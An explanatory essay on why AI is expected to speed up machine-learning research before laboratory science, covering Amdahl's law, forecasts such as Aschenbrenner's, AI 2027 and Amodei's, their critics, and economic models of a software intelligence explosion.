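# Why AI is expected to speed up AI research before laboratory science, and whether the gains carry over

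## What sets the pace of research on computers and in laboratories

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read papers, write code and plan experiments for scientists in many fields. Many forecasters expect this help to speed up machine-learning research, the work of building better AI, before it speeds up chemistry, biology and materials science. This is mainly because machine-learning researchers can test an idea by changing a program and running it, while chemists and biologists usually have to obtain a material, experiment on it and wait for the result.

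A small example from computer research and one from laboratory research show where the time goes. In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gave an AI agent, a program that can take a series of actions on a computer by itself, a small language model to improve overnight. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU), checks a score, keeps the change if the score improved, and starts again. The laboratory example is the cancer screen described in the *Standard Operating Procedures* of the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency. The institute tests chemical compounds on sixty lines of human tumour cells to find those that slow the cells' growth or kill them. Both examples follow the same six steps.

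| Step | Training a small language model | Screening compounds on tumour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A change to the code that might help the model learn faster | A compound that might stop tumour cells growing |
| Design | Choose what to alter, such as the model's size or structure; the data, time limit and scoring stay fixed | Start with one high concentration of the compound, against all sixty cell lines |
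| Preparation | Edit one file | Weigh the compound, send it by courier and dissolve it; put 250 to 2,500 cells in each well of a plastic plate and let them grow for 24 hours |
| Run | 5 minutes of training | 72 hours of exposure to the compound |
| Measurement | The program prints a score for how well the model predicts unfamiliar text | Add a reagent that gives off light where cells are alive, and measure the light |
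| Analysis | Compare the score with the best so far; keep the change or drop it | Compare growth with that of untreated cells; send active compounds to a second round at five concentrations |

Coming up with ideas, designing experiments and analysing results are *cognitive labour* both on computers and in laboratories. The term covers the thinking, reading, coding, planning and analysis in research, whether people or AI systems do them. In Karpathy's set-up, preparing the experiment is cognitive labour too, because it means writing code. If an AI system did all the cognitive labour instantly, each of his experiments would still need five minutes of training. The cancer screen would still take at least four days, one for the cells to grow and three for the exposure.

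Robots at the institute already dissolve the compounds, and a technician inspects a vial only when a robot flags it as cloudy. Even a full robot laboratory, in which machines prepare, run and measure experiments with little human handling, would have to wait those four days for the cells. Research on computers and in laboratories follows the same loop of guessing, testing and revising, and AI agents can take part in both. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) compares its agents, which make scientific software run faster, with SynAgent, which follows a similar loop in a physical materials laboratory.

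### Speed, volume and cost

*Cycle time* is the time from having an idea to reading the result of the experiment that tests it. *Throughput* is the number of experiments that a team can complete in a given period. A laboratory can have a long cycle time and still have very high throughput. The institute's plates hold 352 compounds at a time, so with sixty cell lines, one four-day batch can test more than 21,000 pairings of compound and cell line. Karpathy's agent completes about twelve runs an hour, or some 1,150 in four days.

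The agent has more chances to learn than the chemists do. It sees the result of each run before it chooses the next, so it can go through over a thousand rounds of trial and correction in four days. The chemists get one round because they must pick all 352 compounds before they see any result.

*Cost per trial* is the money, computing power and material that one experiment uses. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, assume that an hour on one GPU costs $1.50 to $3.00 in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). At that price, a five-minute run costs 13 to 25 cents, not counting the cost of running the agent. The cancer screen needs only about ten milligrams of a typical compound, but somebody has to make or extract it first.

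An experiment can be easy to run and still give weak evidence, so researchers also face the *burden of checking a result*, meaning the time, money and effort needed to establish that it is right and means what it seems to mean. Checking is easy in mathematics, where Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, lets a computer verify an argument step by step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says such tools have removed a critical bottleneck, and suggests that disciplines may speed up at different rates depending on how well they can remove similar ones. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, put biomedicine near the other end of the range, because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

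Karpathy's set-up looks closer to mathematics. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same five-minute task, and its rules count a run as a failed experiment if it crashes, exceeds the time limit or prints no usable score, unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug. Nobody has to judge whether the result is interesting. But the score shows only which version of a small model learns best in five minutes on one machine. Finding out whether the same change helps a model thousands of times larger may take a far more expensive run. The cancer screen has a similar weakness, since a compound that kills cells in a plate may do nothing for a patient. Both fields use cheap tests in place of expensive ones, which are bigger training runs in AI and tests on animals and people in medicine.

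*Experimental compute* is the computing power that AI researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the computing power used to train the final product. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about a tenth of what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments, AI-generated training data and other development work. They also note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

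Research is *compute-bound* when the computing power available for experiments is the main limit on its pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of work inside that AI company, comes close to describing this when it says that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still require compute. Research is *laboratory-bound* when the main limit is physical experiments, including the materials, instruments, organisms and patients they need and the time they take. These waits can last hours or months. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites two to six hours as the usual time for sintering, in which a furnace fuses powder into a solid. One biomedical researcher surveyed for the paper had a project that looked for an effect three months after an intervention.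 Better planning can't shorten those three months, although it might make the study less likely to need repeating.

### Where the contrast blurs

AI research also has slow physical steps. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. That is far longer than the cancer screen. Epoch AI estimates that the length of such runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and it puts the economic limit at around nine months. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later and train for less time.

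Chips also need factories, buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a rough rule that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time it takes to get the machines running. Chan and colleagues distinguish software from hardware for this reason. A better AI system can contribute to research almost immediately, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. AI research is therefore fast as long as existing chips are enough.

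Much of natural science already happens on computers. Hebenstreit and colleagues divide biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing, and only one of them, carrying out the experiment, is physical. Some projects don't need even that task. A biologist who searches a database of gene sequences, for example, may have an answer within minutes. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) reports that a growing share of novel, high-impact research relies on AI and supercomputers, in nearly every discipline. "Compute-bound" and "laboratory-bound" are therefore better labels for projects than for whole fields, since one biologist may work entirely on a computer, as Karpathy's agent does, while a colleague breeds mice.

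### Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows how much a project gains when only part of it gets faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward the idea in 1967, to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, s is the factor by which that work gets faster, and S is the overall speed-up. When AI speeds up the work, s is a kind of *uplift*, the factor by which AI help raises a researcher's output or speed. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

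Two hypothetical projects each take 100 days. In the machine-learning project, people spend 85 days thinking and coding and 15 days waiting for training runs. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, those 85 days become 8.5 and the project takes 23.5 days, which is about 4.3 times faster overall. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the 15 days of waiting would limit the overall speedup to about 6.7 times. In the laboratory project, thinking and coding take 40 days and the physical work takes 60. The same tenfold help cuts the total to 64 days, which is about 1.6 times faster, and the limit is about 1.7 times.

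The gap between the two projects depends on how much AI speeds up thinking and coding. If AI only doubles their speed, the machine-learning project runs 1.7 times faster and the laboratory project 1.25 times, a difference that would be hard to notice in practice. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, the machine-learning project runs 6.3 times faster and the laboratory project just under 1.7 times, with almost nothing left to gain from even faster thinking.

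The formula is the same whatever the slow part is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work in which the slow part is human judgement about unfamiliar problems. If that is right, a machine-learning project could reach its maximum speedup while many of its chips sit unused.

Hebenstreit and colleagues use a similar formula, with a separate term for biological time that cannot be shortened. Their hypothetical project lasts 36 months: 24 of cognitive work, 9 of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and 3 of biological waiting. They suppose that AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster and the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, and biological waiting rises from 8% of the schedule to 83%.

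The result depends heavily on p, which is easy to overstate. The eight biomedical researchers surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues attributed 73% of their projects' duration to cognitive tasks, well above the 40% in the invented laboratory project. But "cognitive" there includes ethics approval and publication, where much of the time is spent waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another source in which a reviewer's work takes about six hours per round. An AI system that reads a manuscript in seconds saves some of those six hours, but it doesn't shorten the rest of the 17 weeks unless journals change how they work.

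### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that the law's assumptions, including a fixed split between work that can be sped up and work that can't, no longer fit modern computers. They fit research even less well, because better thinking can change which experiments a project needs.

Laboratories can compensate for slow trials by running them in parallel. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more computer processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Likewise, a laboratory with faster planning could test ten ideas in the 60 days it used to spend on one. It would need more incubators and staff, just as an AI company would need more GPUs. Running trials in parallel would help little where each trial depends on the result of the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that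 robotic systems owe their gains mainly to parallel and round-the-clock operation, so throughput may rise a lot while the time each experiment takes hardly changes.

Choosing better trials can speed up research further. Suppose the 60 physical days in the invented laboratory project are ten consecutive trials of six days each. If better choices get to the answer in five trials, the physical work falls to 30 days. With tenfold faster thinking as well, the project takes 34 days. That is 2.9 times faster than before, above the supposed ceiling of 1.7, even though each trial still takes six days. The standard method of this kind is *active learning*, in which a model picks each new experiment based on the results so far. It saves less time for a team that already chooses its experiments well.

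Prediction can replace some trials. A reliable simulation of how a compound acts on a cell would make part of the cancer screen unnecessary. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave this possibility out of their estimates because it is hard to predict and quantify, so their figures could be too low if simulation improves a great deal. AI researchers already do something similar when they train small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible but say it is not yet clear from the data how much large-scale testing it could replace. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to research, such as thinking, can replace another, such as compute or laboratory capacity. Amdahl's law in effect assumes an elasticity of zero, meaning that one input cannot replace another at all.

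## Forecasts that put AI research first, and their critics

Forecasters expect AI research to speed up before chemistry or biology partly because a training run can take as little as five minutes. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, add that AI researchers do most of their work on computers and have many clear measures of success, and that a company that automated this work would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own working methods in detail, hold data on them that nobody else has, and can use each new model to help develop the next one almost at once. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends and tentatively expect AI systems to manage months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028.

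Four of the paper's 22 authors work at companies that build or sell AI: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. They can see more of how research at these companies is changing than outsiders can, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The paper would be unusual as promotion, though, because its authors, most of them academics or policy researchers, ask governments to watch AI companies more closely and warn that people could lose control of AI systems.

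Fast results also help developers train the AI systems that do the research. According to Chan and colleagues, recent models got better at mathematics and coding by making many attempts and learning from the ones that worked. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can change a program, run it and see whether the change helped. A model learning biology may have to rely on real experiments, whose results are slower, noisier and more expensive. Slow experiments would then delay both biology research and the training of AI systems that could do it well.

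Some of these reasons apply well beyond AI research. AI research is done on a computer, which is a reason to expect AI to speed it up before the cancer screen, but not before mathematics or ordinary software engineering, which are just as digital and often easier to check. The case for AI research in particular depends more on the motives of the companies that build the models, which want this work automated and know it best.

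Success in AI research is also harder to measure than the list suggests. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the work into running experiments, which is mostly coding, and choosing which ones to run. A test can show whether code works, but nobody has a quick test of whether research will matter to the field. They therefore expect AI to automate the coding before it automates the choice of experiments. Biologists also have to choose experiments, and they learn more slowly than AI researchers whether they chose well.

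### How forecasters get from AI research to the laboratory

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published one of the best-known forecasts of rapid AI progress in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expects that soon after AI can do an AI researcher's job, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. They would work on *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. By his estimate, efficiency had been improving about threefold a year. He thinks the automated researchers could fit a decade of such progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less.

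In Aschenbrenner's forecast, automated AI researchers would increase research effort roughly a million times but make progress only ten times faster, mainly because they would share a limited supply of experimental compute. He roughly estimates that AI research will run 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, and at least ten times faster in 2028 or 2029.

He then expects AI to compress the next century of research and development, across many fields, into a matter of years. His argument depends on robotics. He argues that robot hardware is nearly good enough and that the main thing missing is software to control it. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but no similar store of robot movements exists. He expects automated AI researchers to find a way around this, and he allows a few years at most for testing robots and building the first large batches.

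This brief argument that robots could take over a technician's job is reasonable, but it doesn't show that experiments would then run much faster. Aschenbrenner mostly assumes that they would. He says that laboratory work and human experiments might make biology hard to automate, and that AI research can go first because it needs neither. In the other sciences, he imagines robots moving at least ten times faster than people, but the cells in the cancer screen would still need four days.

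AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, tells a similar story in more detail. In co-author Scott Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and it reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander applies the same order to dangers. He expects people to fear AI hacking before they fear AI-enabled bioterrorism, partly because AI is improving so quickly at coding.

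The table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates for the jump to superintelligence. They assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stays fixed.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of progress in AI software | Time to next milestone, people only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer but much faster | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | About 4 months |
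| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best researcher but much faster | 25 times | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any person | 250 times | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than any person | 2,000 times | – | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding gets about 100 times faster, but the first speed-up is only fivefold because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. Most of that fivefold speed-up is based on guesses about how faster coding could make better use of the chips, for example by catching bugs before a run starts.

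Kokotajlo and Lifland used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research. One multiplied together separate guesses about each source of speed and gave a factor of 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The other two gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely on small, informal surveys. One survey was of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and another was of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this, and later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

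These factors measure the speed of progress in AI software, not in science generally, so a factor of 2,000 in the last row doesn't mean that mice breed or cells divide any faster. The move from AI research to other fields happens between the last two rows, when a system that excels at AI research becomes one that excels at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the size of that jump by comparing it with the previous one. Their 80% range for how long the jump would take people working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years, which suggests they have almost no idea. Even a system that had made the jump would cover only the cognitive labour of biology, and the bench work would remain.

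The authors have since changed their dates several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, moved full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the change came from expecting less help from AI systems that can do only part of the work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the estimates earlier for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

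In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly. It now extends three trends: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and the revenue of AI companies. All three give similar dates. The dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows and that no government slows it. The model also accounts for the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

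These revisions have improved the forecast for coding and AI research, but the step from there to other kinds of work has had less attention. The AI Futures Project called the December model's translation from AI research skills to general ones "very rough". Even if the model's dates for AI research are right, they give little indication of when chemistry laboratories would see an effect.

### Amodei's case for faster biology

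Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a much fuller argument about biology. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, predicts that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period begins with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI: millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory equipment. He assumes that such a system will exist and leaves open how it comes about, so his forecast does not depend on whether automated AI research produces it.

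Amodei accepts that experiments can take weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people. He still argues for a tenfold speed-up, because a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. These are mainly tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and better microscopes. By his rough count, one such discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks cleverer researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

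He gives several reasons. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many successful projects were small and unfashionable, so money alone doesn't explain them. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. And some came years later than they could have. For example, he says scientists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

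CRISPR is a weaker example than he suggests, because at least some of the 25 years between the first observation and the gene-editing tool went on laboratory work. Scientists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't know what they were for. Experiments published in 2007 showed that the sequences helped bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. A brilliant reader of the literature might have guessed the function sooner, but somebody would still have had to test the guess on living bacteria.

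The tenfold figure also depends on what happens to the rest of biology. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress would then be 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of it would take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that almost everything else in biology follows from the big discoveries. That may be true in the long run, but a discovery such as a new microscope doesn't shorten the studies that people then do with it.

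He stops at a factor of about ten because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and each takes a certain time. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year. Of the three forecasts, his is the only one with an argument of any length for faster laboratory science, and it also has the most modest estimate of the result. He treats clinical trials as a separate problem and thinks they would go faster for drugs that work very well.

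Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that for Amodei's forecast to come true, biologists would need to get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting high-quality data. This is close to Amodei's own view, since he expects AI to invent better methods, but it makes the forecast depend on improvements in the laboratory as well as in AI.

### The critics

Some of the strongest doubts about whether the gains will carry over come from people who expect AI research to speed up. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of unusual materials and comply with regulations. For instance, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and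 give it to each patient.

The biologist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the leaders of AI companies are repeating an old mistake. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came only in the late 1990s, after organisations had changed how they worked. Blekhman expects science to follow the same path, or a worse one. He cites a study in which about 90% of firms reported that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. However, the study covered businesses in general, so it is weak evidence about research.

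His account of biology is more persuasive. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from application. Researchers also wait for ethics committees, legal agreements between universities, shared instruments and mice with the right genes. He points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time.

If thinking takes up 5% of a project's time, as in Blekhman's illustration, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.05 times faster. If it takes up 73%, the figure from Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey, which counts a lot of waiting as cognitive work, the limit is 3.7 times. Both limits are well below Amodei's factor of ten. To reach that, AI would have to either take over work that fills at least 90% of a project's time or change the experiments themselves.

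Amodei does expect this. He complains that people think of AI as a tool for analysing data, when he means a "virtual biologist" that runs the whole research process and invents new methods. Blekhman is mostly describing the tools scientists have now, which search papers, suggest hypotheses and analyse results. So they disagree less about today's laboratories than it first appears, and more about institutions. Some discoveries were delayed because other scientists wouldn't support them. Amodei takes these delays as evidence that more intelligence would help, while Blekhman would probably take them as evidence that funders and universities need to change. On this Blekhman seems to be right, because even a clever applicant has to wait for the grant committee.

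Blekhman's best example shows that determined people can shorten physical work. A start-up called Capable announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own facility for animal experiments, got protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman stresses that these changes, not the AI, made the process fast. This supports his view that better models alone won't speed up laboratory work. But it also means that today's waiting times are a poor guide to the minimum, at least for companies with enough money to rebuild their laboratories.

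Most of the obstacles he describes hardly exist at an AI company, where researchers don't need a grant or an animal-care committee's approval to start a training run. His argument therefore supports the view that AI research will speed up first, but it also gives reason to doubt that the gains will carry over quickly to biology.

The same is partly true of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to rearrange their work and are rightly careful where mistakes can hurt people. This delay is a serious problem for hospitals and drug companies but a smaller one for an AI company, which can start using its own model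 on the day it is ready.

But Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate doubt about AI research itself. They argue that researchers in the field tend to crowd around popular ideas, so a lot of new work need not bring much progress. A workforce of copies of one model could have this problem badly. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worry about this, and multiply one of their estimates by a factor between about 0.25 and 0.95 because copies share the same blind spots. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares their view with AI 2027 and argues that a middle ground is hard to find. But there is more room for agreement on the narrower question of which field speeds up first.

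In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the idea that AI research will come first. They argue that research jobs require such a wide range of skills that by the time AI can do all of them, it will already be able to do much of the other work in the economy. They also think that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, so AI would bring larger gains by doing ordinary work on a huge scale. On this view, laboratories would benefit from AI mostly in the same way as other workplaces, through cheaper equipment and more robots, and wouldn't have to wait for a burst of progress in AI research.

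Aschenbrenner answers part of this by agreeing that the tasks AI can't do would hold back the economy as a whole, but arguing that AI research is only a small part of it. Barbers might still be cutting hair while AI did all the research at an AI company. Since then, AI companies have automated coding well ahead of most other jobs, which supports his view on that part of the work. The question remains open for research as a whole, because choosing experiments, managing people and judging results could still need the broad skills that Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

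The two routes can also operate together. When the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in mid-2026, Lifland shortened his estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He still expects AI research to lead, but his estimate now also takes these other kinds of automation into account.

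### How earlier forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

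Todd also underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He based his 2026 estimates on four sources of progress that he expected to continue through 2028, and all four have continued so far: initial training on huge amounts of data, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

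Forecasters who looked only one year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast with the results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and about right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. It was too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get.

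This evidence should make people more willing to believe fast forecasts about AI software, but it is much less useful for judging forecasts about laboratories. Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, hacking, computer use and machine learning, none of which requires laboratory work. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. That is some reason not to defer entirely to biologists about biology, or to AI researchers about AI, but the result doesn't show whether progress in one field speeds up the other.

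No one can grade Amodei's forecast yet either. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his 5 to 10 years start only when it does. Even on that schedule, his half-century of progress in biology would not be due until some time between 2031 and 2036. A useful earlier test would be to track measures such as the number of months between a new idea for a drug and the first result in animals, or the number of rounds of experiments chemists need to find a material with a given property. If those numbers fell sharply while AI research sped up, the gains would have begun to carry over.

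## Economic models of AI research when computing power is fixed

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI software eventually progresses 2,000 times faster than it would with people alone, while computing power for training stays fixed. A speed-up like that would need a feedback loop. A more efficient AI system lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and their work can make the next system more efficient still. If this loop keeps speeding itself up through better software alone, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. Laboratory science mostly lacks such a loop, since a new cancer drug, for example, doesn't help chemists find the next one.

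The loop could also die away, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, a company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which produces one paper a month. The first two papers double the system's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but something the example leaves out, such as the physical limits of the chips, would stop the process before then.

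### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation based on one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage falls as A rises.

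Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = c·A, where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate in percentage terms:

(dA/dt)/A = c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. The ratio r = λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the papers example, r is about 0.6 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes one and a half times as many.

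Progress could still be very fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson think that replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers might cut the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two. This would be a one-off jump, whether progress then sped up or slowed down. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in ten months.

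### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because ideas also get harder to find for human researchers. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must be offsetting the growing difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of r for computer vision, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The central estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

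Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

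Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. They measured effort by counting papers, which misses ideas from outside a subfield. For instance, language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision research. Including such outside work might raise r, since research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

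When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, their estimate of r changed to slightly below 1. They based this estimate on the period from late 2022, when the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency in the field roughly tripled.

A bigger problem with all these estimates is that research has needed compute as well as labour. Compute grew during the years the data cover, but it stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. If companies spend sensibly, that share also measures compute's contribution, and research effort is proportional to K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), where K is experimental compute. With K fixed, doubling research effort takes eight times as much labour. The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to r/3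 > 1, and central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become effective values of 0.4 to 0.6. Of the estimates above, only the one for logic problems would meet this condition.

### A formula for labour and compute

Dividing by three still assumes that extra labour helps without limit, although less and less. Economists use a more general formula, known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, that allows for a harder limit. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

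Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour. Each is measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α (alpha) is compute's share, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, the pace of progress has a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and with K still at 1 the formula becomes Y = α^(1/ρ). With α at one half and ρ at −0.4, Y is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as today. The table gives the pace for other values, with α at one half throughout.

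| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
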